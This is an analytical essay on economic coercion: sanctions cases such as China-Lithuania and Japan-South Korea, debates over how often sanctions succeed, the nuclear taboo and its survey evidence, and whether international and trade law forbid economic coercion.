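Lithuania's exports to China fell by about 80% in the first ten months of 2022. Taiwan offered investment and credit, and the EU brought a WTO case, which it later dropped. Lithuania's president soon said that the name of Taiwan's office there had been a mistake, but the office was still using it when the WTO case lapsed in January 2025. China lost little trade over the dispute but did lose goodwill. Estonia and Latvia left China's forum for central and eastern European countries in 2022, though China's closeness to Russia had also put them off.

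### Japan and South Korea, 2019

Nine years after the rare earths dispute, Japan used a chokepoint against South Korea. South Korea's supreme court had ruled in 2018 that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims and wanted the South Korean government to deal with the rulings. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence, which could take up to 90 days, for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: fluorinated polyimide, used in displays, and photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, used to make chips. In August it also took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners.

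Japan made no official demand. Its government said it had found weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and denied retaliating for the rulings, although ministers also spoke of a loss of trust over the labour dispute. A demand that a government denies making is hard for the target to meet or for anyone else to condemn.

South Korea got about 90% of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and chips were its largest export. The feared shutdown did not happen. Japan granted licences, though slowly, and Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks. Samsung bought some photoresist from a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and Korean firms learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride. In 2020 South Korea imported over 80% less hydrogen fluoride from Japan than in 2018. Japanese suppliers lost that business, and Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and holidays. In September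 2019, 58% fewer South Koreans visited Japan than a year earlier.

Japan eventually got much of what it wanted. In March 2023 a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the workers in place of the Japanese companies, and Japan lifted the controls on the three materials the same month. But Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Tokyo and was worried about North Korea. By then the controls, which had lasted almost four years without changing his predecessor's position, did little harm.

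### Scoring success

Famous disputes are a poor sample for judging how often sanctions work. As Felbermayr and colleagues note, some sanctions are famous because they failed and so dragged on for decades, like the American embargo on Cuba. In the 1980s the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott tried to avoid this problem by collecting every case they could find since 1914. In the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), they counted 40 of 115 cases as successes, or about a third. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) covered 174 cases in the third edition and again found that about a third succeeded.

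They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least 3 on both. If the sender won completely but sanctions made only a minor contribution, the product is 4 × 2 = 8, a failure. Japan's controls on South Korea might get a 3 for the result and a 2 for the contribution, which also falls short. A 3 for the result means only that the sender was somewhat successful. The team explained in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, that total victory is rare in diplomacy and that they had not required it.

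Results vary with the goal. In the third edition, 22 of 43 attempts to win a modest policy change, such as the release of a few prisoners, succeeded. Those attempts did better against friendly countries, which have more to lose from a quarrel, and against democracies, where more people argue for the concession. This may make allies tempting targets, as Drezner suspected.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only 5. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession followed the threat or use of sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. He attributed 18 outcomes to force. Hyderabad, for instance, fell to the Indian army in four days in 1948, and American-backed coups removed several governments that were also under sanctions. He found no real concession in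 8 other cases, classed 6 as trade disputes, and could not tell what had decided the remaining 3.

Most of the fall comes from how Pape treated force. Overthrowing governments had been the most successful use of sanctions in the 1990 edition, with 11 successes in 21 attempts, and Pape attributed 9 of those 11 to invasions, guerrilla wars or coups. He asked whether sanctions could achieve the goal without force, while Hufbauer's team asked whether they had helped, so sanctions that weakened a government before a coup could count as a success for Hufbauer's team but not for Pape.

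Pape sometimes disagrees with Hufbauer and colleagues about what happened. They count Taiwan as a success, because it gave up plans for a plant to reprocess nuclear fuel under mild American pressure in the 1970s. Pape counts it as a failure, because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing and then carried on.

Pape's recount could only lower the success rate, because he re-examined the claimed successes but not the 75 failures. He found five successes in 115 cases, or about 4%. Leaving out the 27 cases that he attributed to force, classed as trade disputes or could not decide raises the rate only to 5 in 88, or about 6%. His result still depends on a demanding test of cause, since he normally gave a military threat all the credit if it came shortly before a concession. In *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), he defended the recount against Elliott's criticism. Baldwin thought that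 the participants in this debate were partly talking about different things, and the figures support that view. Pape's rate is more relevant to a government that is considering sanctions alone, and Hufbauer's to one that will combine them with other pressure.

### Threats that senders never carried out

Both counts leave out much of the best evidence that coercion works. A target that expects to give in once sanctions begin is better off giving in when it is threatened, and then the sender has no reason to impose them. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on targets that had decided to resist, so a study of imposed sanctions alone covers the hardest cases.

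Suppose a government threatens 100 countries with sanctions and 40 of them yield at once. It drops the matter with 10 and imposes sanctions on the other 50, of which 15 later yield. Its sanctions succeeded in 30% of the cases where it imposed them, but its policy of threatening sanctions succeeded in 55% of all cases.

To test this idea, the political scientist Clifton Morgan and his colleagues built a dataset that includes threats. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in over half of its cases. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, concludes that sanctions look much more useful when the count includes threats. But the dataset includes many disputes over trade practices, where little is at stake and compromise is easy, and which Pape would have excluded. It also leaves out most private threats, whether or not they worked, and most policies that governments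 never tried because they could guess the response.

Threats may also work less well than they used to. Before the 1970s, large countries were no more likely to impose sanctions on small countries than on those closer to their own size, but since the 1990s they have become steadily more likely to do so. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that small countries used to give in to a threat, but can now defy it because they can more easily trade with someone else. If so, part of the growth in the number of sanctions comes from threats becoming weaker rather than governments becoming more ambitious.

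The newest figures do not show clearly how often sanctions work. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, about 40% of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, while the remaining 40% are still in force. Counting only the cases that have ended, the success rate is about two thirds. These figures may overstate success, because the database relies on public documents and official announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and a government that wants to drop an embarrassing policy may well declare that it has worked.

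Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, sums up the results from five datasets as "statistical mediocrity". By a reasonable estimate, about a third of imposed sanctions achieve a good part of their stated aim. In these cases the aim is usually modest, and other pressure often helps. Including threatened sanctions raises the figure to about half. Sanctions rarely make a government stop a war or give up power, and most experts did not expect the 2022 sanctions on Russia to do so.

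### A common tool with modest results

This record makes a taboo hard to establish. Officials can hardly regard a measure as unthinkable when about 600 such programmes are in force and their own government runs some of them. Many of the countries that would have to condemn sanctions are among those that use them most. A weapon that nobody has used for decades is easier to stigmatize, because no ministry depends on it and no government has to admit that it was wrong to use it.

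The modest success rate also means that governments would lose less by giving up sanctions than the popularity of sanctions suggests. But a sender usually loses little by trying. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that even a 30% chance of success may therefore make sanctions worthwhile, and that failed sanctions make the next threat more believable. This sender's calculation leaves out what people in the target country lose, and it gives governments a reason to continue sanctions they expect to fail.

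A success rate measures how often the sender got its way, not whether coercion does good. If a small country quickly gives in to an unjust threat, that counts as a success, even though it is what a norm against coercion would most need to prevent. The most effective threats work before any sanctions are imposed, so they leave none to count. They may also never become public, so outsiders would have trouble enforcing a norm against them.

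Some reformers therefore propose narrower limits. Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, respond to the same growth in sanctions by proposing a treaty that would protect civilians from the harshest measures and leave governments free to use the rest. Governments have already given up most complete embargoes, so they would have to change less under such a treaty than under a general ban. The treaty would not have covered China's duties on Australian wine or Japan's licences for photoresist.

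## How does the nuclear taboo work, and how strong is it?

Governments impose sanctions routinely, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nuclear-armed states have lost wars since then, some of them to opponents without nuclear weapons. Some scholars attribute this non-use to a taboo, meaning that governments and publics believe nobody may use nuclear weapons first. Non-use alone does not show that a taboo exists, since a state may also hold back because it fears retaliation or because a bomb would not help it.

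### How the taboo formed

The atomic bomb carried no special stigma in 1945. Air forces had already burned down cities in Europe and Japan, and Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) traces the change in attitude inside the American government by looking at who had to justify themselves. In 1945, the few officials with doubts had to argue against using the bomb. By the mid-1960s, an official needed a good reason even to study its use.

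In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributes much of the taboo to pressure from a grassroots peace movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The US government resisted any ban because it relied on nuclear weapons for its own defence. Treaties, such as those creating nuclear-free zones, gradually narrowed the circumstances in which a state could justify using the bomb, but they did not settle whether every use was unacceptable. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally unlawful but could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

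### Korea, 1953

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end a stalemated war in Korea. Neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and it now included small weapons for battlefield use. Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring.

Eisenhower told his advisers to treat the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and to compare it with other weapons on cost and military effect. At a meeting on 31 March, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted at the same meeting that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept that admission secret until December 1996.

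Tannenwald relies on declassified minutes like these, along with memoirs and interviews. She looks for two signs of a taboo: officials counting other people's revulsion as a drawback of using the bomb, and officials saying that using it would simply be wrong. Eisenhower and Dulles showed only the first sign. Their words are still good evidence, because the two men spoke in private and had no reason to invent a constraint they disliked.

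The outcome in Korea is weaker evidence of a taboo. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China, partly with atomic weapons, if the peace talks broke down. China accepted terms within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald argues that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and left time for a settlement. But Eisenhower approved the plan, so he did not find using atomic weapons unthinkable, and the norm at most made their use politically harder.

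The taboo was stronger by the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that nuclear use had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Richard Nixon apparently did not share the moral objection. In 1969 his staff drew up a plan to escalate the war, possibly with nuclear strikes on supply routes, and he dropped it after mass protests. But the plan also included heavy conventional bombing and an invasion of North Vietnam, so opposition to any escalation could explain his decision just as well as a nuclear taboo could.

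### A difference in kind

In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, tried to interest State Department planners in unusual weapon designs. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would produce only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all, and Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, regardless of its effects or location.

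In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) explains why such a reaction can make sense. By about 1960, engineers had learned to build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional explosives. One American warhead of that period had the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, roughly a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb, so it was comparable to ordinary bombs in the damage it could do.

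Schelling cares less about how much damage a weapon does than about whether enemies can agree on a limit without discussing it. Two states at war may both want to keep the war from growing, but each has to guess where the other will stop. Both can guess and check a rule of "no nuclear weapons", but with "only small nuclear weapons" they would still have to settle how small, how many and against which targets, and each would be tempted to stretch the answers in its own favour. Once a war has gone nuclear, there is no obvious next place to stop. A nuclear weapon that does little harm can therefore still be dangerous, because using it removes the one limit that everybody recognizes.

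Schelling finds the same habit elsewhere in war. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria landed briefly at North Korean airstrips on their way to bomb American forces, so that the raids would count as coming from Korea. The United States never bombed the airbases in China. In the 1960s and 1970s, opponents of the neutron bomb, which would kill people but do fairly little damage to buildings, argued that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed less terrible.

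Tannenwald objects that this line did not exist until people drew it. In the 1950s the American government wanted a different one, under which any weapon was acceptable against a military target. Her account fits fairly well with Schelling's, since campaigners and diplomats helped decide where the line would go, and its simplicity helps explain why it has lasted.

The taboo has also strengthened with time. President Johnson said in 1964 that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of 19 "peril-filled years" without nuclear use. Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment in non-use, which a single explosion could destroy. He admitted he did not know what would follow. A second Hiroshima might renew the horror, or a small, successful strike might make the weapons look useful.

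### Rival explanations

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for nuclear restraint. It accounts well for restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other's cities. It does not explain why the United States held back in Korea and Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since none of their opponents had nuclear weapons. An opponent's ally might have had them, but McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little influence on US decisions about Vietnam.

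Nuclear weapons may also have gone unused because they had little military value in these wars. In 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff saw few good targets in Korea. They wanted to save their small stockpile for Europe, and they feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald replies that only the officers who wanted to use the bomb found targets for it. American forces were also badly prepared to fight a nuclear war on the battlefield, partly because President Truman disliked the weapon and had not pressed for such preparations.

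This is a fair reply, but it makes her theory harder to test. If the taboo can cause a shortage of targets or trained crews, hardly any military reason for restraint could count against the theory.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2009) argues that nuclear restraint is an informal norm within a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. People do not weigh the advantages of incest or cannibalism, and societies punish those who commit them. Nuclear states, however, train to use their weapons and announce when they would do so. Leaders know how terrible the weapons are, and they expect that using one would ruin their country's reputation and set a bad precedent. Each decision to hold back makes the next one easier. The tradition also suits the nuclear powers because it helps to discourage other countries from building bombs.

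How officials reason and what changes their minds can help distinguish a taboo from a tradition. Under a taboo, we would expect them to refuse even to discuss using nuclear weapons. A group of elder statesmen who advised Johnson in March 1968 did this, calling atomic weapons "unthinkable" with no sign of debate. Under Paul's tradition, we would expect officials to weigh the damage to their reputation, and to be willing to use the weapons if the stakes are high enough or the act can stay secret. Tannenwald's own reading of Nixon fits a tradition better, since she sees little reason to doubt that he would have used small nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have hidden it.

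The best test of the taboo would be a case in which a leader was losing to a non-nuclear enemy, had a suitable target, and expected neither retaliation nor outrage. No case since 1945 clearly meets all those conditions, which is one reason researchers turned to surveys.

### What the surveys found

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians, but their chances of success varied. When both had a 90% chance, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Respondents therefore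 had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many would set it aside for a better chance of success.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an assault on Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers, but a nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end the war. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 55.6% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 47.7% preferred one that would kill two million. About 60% said they would approve if the president ordered either strike, including some who would not have chosen it themselves.

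Comparing conventional and nuclear strikes with the same death toll helps to separate the aversion to nuclear weapons from the aversion to killing civilians. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* reports that 67% of respondents preferred a conventional strike to the invasion, even though the strike would kill 100,000 people. Support was only about 11 percentage points lower when the strike was nuclear and would kill the same number.

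Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario in the autumn of 2024 with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk. In one version they gave no number and described only political tension over the war. The table compares the share of respondents who preferred a nuclear strike.

| Study and expected American deaths | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
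|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, 20,000 | 55.6% | 47.7% |
| Slovic and colleagues, no number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support was lower in the newer study even with twice as many soldiers at risk. This may not mean that opinion has shifted, because the participants were paid online volunteers, split about equally between Republicans and Democrats. The steep rise in support within the study as the number of soldiers at risk grew is more informative, because that number should have made little difference if most people found nuclear use unthinkable. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers.

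Slovic and colleagues later offered all participants both strikes. Among those who had first seen only the deadlier strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose once they could choose the less deadly one, which would kill 100,000. A nuclear strike can look moderate beside a worse one, which should worry anyone who relies on Schelling's line.

It is debatable how much we can infer about a real crisis from these answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. In the Iran story, the bomb is also certain to work, and most of what worried officials in 1953, such as angry allies, is missing. And the taboo Tannenwald describes mainly affects the few people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

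Public opinion still matters to her theory, because Eisenhower and Nixon both decided against using nuclear weapons partly because they feared public opposition. They may have overestimated that opposition. Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% of respondents supported a nuclear strike even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

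### After Russia's threats

Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert days after invading Ukraine in February 2022. That September he said that he would use every available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. The taboo concerns use, so threats alone do not break it. By Tannenwald's count, the United States has seriously considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other country, so threats and the taboo have coexisted from the beginning.

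Russia retreated from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon, although Ukraine had none. The taboo may have contributed, but other factors may have too. The United States had warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used one, Ukraine's scattered troops were poor targets, and China, whose trade Russia needed, had spoken out against nuclear threats. That month the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

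Recent scholars doubt the taboo's strength. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, describes the evidence that norms play only a limited part in public attitudes as "impressive, if contested". It also objects to sorting every explanation into either norms or self-interest, since each covers several reasons for restraint. Slovic and colleagues go further and see no prohibition on first use strong enough to be called a taboo. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2024 peace prize to Nihon Hidankyo, an organization of atomic bomb survivors, it still spoke of a taboo but warned that the taboo was under pressure. On this evidence, Paul's tradition describes the present situation better than a strict taboo does. Governments still expect serious consequences if they use a nuclear weapon first, but some leaders and many citizens can imagine circumstances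 in which they would accept them.

### A checklist

Six features of the nuclear case probably support this restraint. They occur together, so the case cannot show how much each one matters.

- There is a clear threshold. A weapon either is nuclear or is not, and other states can detect an explosion and would know that somebody had crossed the line.
- The harm is visible and immediate. A single bomb can kill tens of thousands of people in a day, and the photographs from Hiroshima showed the world what that looks like.
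- Few states possess the weapons. Only nine do, so most governments can condemn their use without giving up anything of their own.
- The record of non-use is long. After 81 years, any leader who ordered a strike would be the one who ended it.
- Nuclear powers fear retaliation in kind. This fear was weak or absent in several wars in which they held back, but even then a state had reason to worry about a precedent that others might later use against it.
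- The public attaches a stigma to the weapons. Leaders have expected outrage at home and abroad, though the surveys suggest that the stigma may be shallower than they thought.

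## Does international law forbid economic coercion?

International law contains no general ban on economic coercion. A state may usually stop trading with another state, cut off aid to it or shut out its banks for political reasons, unless it has promised not to. Particular measures can still be illegal, most often because they breach a trade treaty. Many developing countries argue that the law already forbids more, and they win large majorities in the UN General Assembly, but the countries that impose most of the sanctions disagree.

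### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, but the Charter does not define force. In 1945, Brazil proposed an amendment to include economic measures, which the drafting committee rejected. Most lawyers have since taken the article to cover only military weapons, however much harm other means may do. *Reconciling the Global North-South Divide on the Use of Force* (Batinga, 2024) traces how this reading prevailed despite resistance from much of the Global South.

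In 1952 Bolivia's delegate to a UN committee on aggression wanted the definition to include unilateral action by one state that deprived another of its income from fair trade or endangered its basic economy. The Soviet bloc made similar proposals. A delegate from Dahomey, now Benin, later argued that industrialized countries could use economic pressure to threaten the political independence of developing countries, which Article 2(4) is supposed to protect.

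Fear of cyberattacks has since made rich countries more open to this way of thinking. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid involves no explosives, but it can do as much harm as bombing the main power station. Many Western lawyers and governments therefore judge such an attack by its "scale and effects". Batinga argues that some sanctions could count as force under the same test, if they cover nearly all of a country's trade and also penalize third countries for dealing with it. The blackouts in Cuba resemble the power-grid example fairly closely.

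The comparison is imperfect because a hacker disables equipment the target owns, while an embargo withholds fuel that nobody was obliged to sell. Batinga answers that sanctions on third countries' trade are probably unlawful anyway, and supporters of the effects test count illegality as a reason to classify an act as force.

A wider definition of force would also be dangerous, because a government under a severe embargo could claim a right to go to war over it. The gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which give the victim a right to fight back in self-defence, and lawyers disagree about how grave a use of force must be to qualify. Japan's wartime leaders defended their 1941 attack on the United States partly as a response to an American oil embargo.

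### The ban on intervention

International law also forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. This rule is part of customary law, which consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. In 1970 the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration without a vote, to state what the Charter's principles mean. Under the declaration, no state may use economic measures to coerce another into "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". Taken literally, that would forbid most of the economic coercion states practise.

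The Assembly repeated nearly the same words in 1974 in Article 32 of the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. This time it held a vote, and the Charter passed 120 to 6 with 10 abstentions. The opponents, including the United States, Britain and West Germany, objected mainly to its terms on compensation for nationalized property, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on coercion. Arab oil producers had ended their embargo against the United States nine months earlier. Some American lawyers had cited the 1970 declaration to argue that the embargo was illegal, while its defenders called it a lawful response to Israel's occupation of Arab land.

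The International Court of Justice considered the question in *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s, the United States had armed and funded rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. It had also stopped aid, cut the amount of Nicaraguan sugar it would import and, in 1985, imposed a trade embargo. In 1986 the Court held that the support for the rebels broke the ban on intervention, but said it was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach of the same rule. The judges gave no reasons, but they probably knew how deeply states disagreed on the question.

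Nicaragua won on a narrower point. The Court found that the US embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956. The treaty therefore bound the United States where the general rule did not. But either side can withdraw from such a treaty, and the United States had already given notice that it was ending this one. In 2018 the Court relied on a similar treaty with Iran to order the United States to ease sanctions on food, medicine and aircraft parts, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending that treaty too.

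### Why coercion has no agreed legal definition

The judges in 1986 called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention but did not define it, and governments have not agreed on a definition since. In 2023, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic attributed much of the difficulty to the rule's lack of exceptions. Under the 1970 declaration, no state may intervene "for any reason whatever". A government that admits its sanctions are coercive comes close to admitting that they are illegal, even if it imposed them to stop a massacre, so governments find it safer to deny that their sanctions are coercive.

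Milanovic distinguishes coercion by extortion from coercion by control. In extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens harm if the target refuses. In control, it removes the target's ability to choose, for example by hacking an election and changing the result. Economic coercion, as a conditional threat, is a form of extortion. A chip ban without a demand is not extortion, and it is probably not control either, because the target can still choose its policies, though it has poorer means of carrying them out. A law based on these two categories would therefore not cover most denial.

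The harder question is which threatened harms turn a demand into extortion. The legality of Trump's tariff threat over Greenland depends on the answer. If the law covers only armed force and a few other acts that states have specifically agreed on, such as funding rebels, the threat was lawful. If it also covers any harm that would violate the target's existing rights, and the tariff would have broken a trade agreement, the threat was unlawful as soon as Trump tied it to the island.

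Milanovic would go further and include lawful measures that do severe harm. Many national legal systems treat blackmail in a similar way. Revealing an affair is legal, and so is asking for money, but demanding money to keep the affair quiet is often a crime. The objection is that nobody knows how severe the harm must be. A loss that would ruin San Marino would barely affect the United States, and a 10% tariff on Danish goods might not be severe enough.

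Milanovic accounts for justified pressure with another part of the rule, which protects a state only in matters it may lawfully decide for itself. Denmark is free to keep Greenland, so pressure to sell it interferes with a protected choice. Russia has no right to invade Ukraine, so sanctions meant only to make it withdraw are not unlawful intervention, however coercive. Many cases are mixed. When Saudi Arabia and its allies cut off Qatar in 2017, some of their 13 demands, such as closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, concerned Qatar's own choices. Others, such as ending alleged support for terrorists, may have concerned Qatar's existing legal duties.

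This solution leaves each government to decide whether its target has broken the law. Milanovic replies that a government acts illegally if it judges wrongly. Acting illegally is a real risk for the government only if a court can hear the case, but often no court has jurisdiction.

### Majorities in the General Assembly

Opponents of sanctions usually use the term "unilateral coercive measures" for economic pressure that the UN Security Council has not authorized. The UN General Assembly votes on such measures several times a year. The vote counts below come from United Nations press releases and, for 2026, from Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026).

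| Subject of the resolution | Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and unilateral coercive measures (committee vote) | 2024 | 127 | 55 | 0 |
| International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures | 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Economic coercion of developing countries | 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |
| US embargo on Cuba | 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| US embargo on Cuba | 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
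| US embargo on Cuba | 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Most African, Asian and Latin American countries vote for these resolutions. Western countries vote against the texts on human rights and the International Day. Australia, Austria and Belgium, for example, opposed the UN General Assembly's *International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025). EU members have usually abstained on the resolution about developing countries, which Iraq put forward on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

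One can argue that these votes are evidence of customary law because about two thirds of the UN's members have supported such resolutions for decades, and even Western governments joined the consensus in 1970. In the Nicaragua case, the Court relied partly on Assembly resolutions to show that states accepted the ban on force as law.

The case against a customary prohibition is stronger. Customary law requires general practice as well as declared belief, and states routinely impose sanctions. Several supporters of the resolutions, including China and Russia, use economic pressure heavily themselves. Both were among the 28 countries that called in October 2026 for an immediate end to all unilateral coercive measures and complained about the growing use of tariffs, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026).

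The wording also limits what the votes can prove. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*, the Assembly urged states to refrain from measures "not in accordance with international law", but that phrase leaves open which measures are unlawful. A speaker presenting the text called its purpose symbolic, according to a United Nations transcript. The resolution in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* goes further, opposing any measure that UN bodies had not authorized. But it covers only measures against developing countries, so it would not apply to China's pressure on Lithuania or Australia. Even if a customary ban formed, states that had objected from the start could claim that it did not bind them.

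In 2024, only the United States and Israel voted against the resolution on the Cuba embargo. But about 50 of the countries that supported it opposed the general text on coercive measures in the same year, so they were objecting to something particular about the embargo, not to economic coercion in general. The Europeans objected mainly to the penalties on foreign companies. An EU law of 1996 forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions, including those on Cuba.

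Batinga sees a growing consensus that such secondary sanctions are unlawful because they regulate foreigners' dealings outside the sender's territory, though the United States does not share this view. This is probably the best-supported legal objection to any common type of sanction. It has had little practical effect because European firms that must choose which of the two laws to obey usually have more to lose in the American market.

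Support for the Cuba resolution has fallen by 57 votes in two years, from 187 in 2024, although the pressure on the island has become much harsher. Seven countries opposed it in 2025, including Argentina, Hungary and Ukraine, the United Nations reported. In 2026 Germany, Italy and Latvia abstained for the first time, after Washington urged governments to abstain or vote no, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Assembly Renews Call to End Cuba Embargo as Support Falls* (2026). A government that changes its vote under pressure has not necessarily changed its view of the law. Some governments may also have voted yes in 2024 mainly because doing so carried no penalty.

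### The security exception in trade law

Trade law gives the targets of coercion more legal grounds to object. WTO members have promised to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings, to treat imports from all members alike and, in most cases, not to ban imports or exports. The Greenland tariff would have conflicted with these promises because it singled out eight countries. China's unannounced block on Lithuanian goods would also conflict with them. South Korea brought a WTO case over Japan's export licences for chip materials but dropped it when the two governments settled their dispute in 2023.

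A government can defend such a measure under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or supplies for armed forces, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments argued over whether the words "which it considers" let the member decide everything, including whether an emergency exists. If they do, the exception could excuse any measure.

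In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether panels can review a state's use of Article XXI. Ukraine had complained about Russia's restrictions on road and rail shipments from Ukraine that crossed Russian territory on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and said that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel lacked this power.

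The panel rejected that argument and left only some of the questions to the member. A panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency, because that is a matter of fact. An emergency means armed conflict, the threat of it, or a serious crisis in or around a state, so ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. The member decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. It also decides whether a measure is necessary, as long as the measure has some plausible connection with those interests.

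Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly amounted to an emergency since 2014. The panel said it did not need to decide who was responsible, so Russia could rely on a conflict that it had largely caused. Under this test, a state may be able to defend economic pressure on a country it has attacked, but not on a peaceful neighbour.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States, finding that its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", were not imposed in time of war or emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and said that the WTO had no authority to review a member's security decisions. It appealed in January 2023, but the WTO's appeal court had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Rulings under appeal are not binding,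 so these did not take effect.

A panel using the 2019 test would probably have rejected a security defence of the Greenland tariff, because there was no armed conflict or comparable crisis between the United States and Denmark apart from Washington's own demand. But the United States could have blocked that ruling in the same way. When China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States gave the same reply, that national security is not a matter for the WTO. The exception for military supplies might also have helped the United States in that case, because advanced chips have military uses.

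### Retorsion and countermeasures

Lawyers divide unfriendly acts between states into retorsion and countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that is lawful without any justification, such as ending aid, refusing visas or stopping trade that no treaty protects. A countermeasure would normally be illegal, but the law permits it in response to another state's breach. If one country breaks a trade agreement, for example, the other may suspend some of its own obligations until the first complies.

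The UN's International Law Commission set out conditions for countermeasures in 2001. An injured state must use them to make the wrongdoer comply with its legal obligations rather than to punish it, and must normally ask it to comply first. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and should be reversible as far as possible. The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf.

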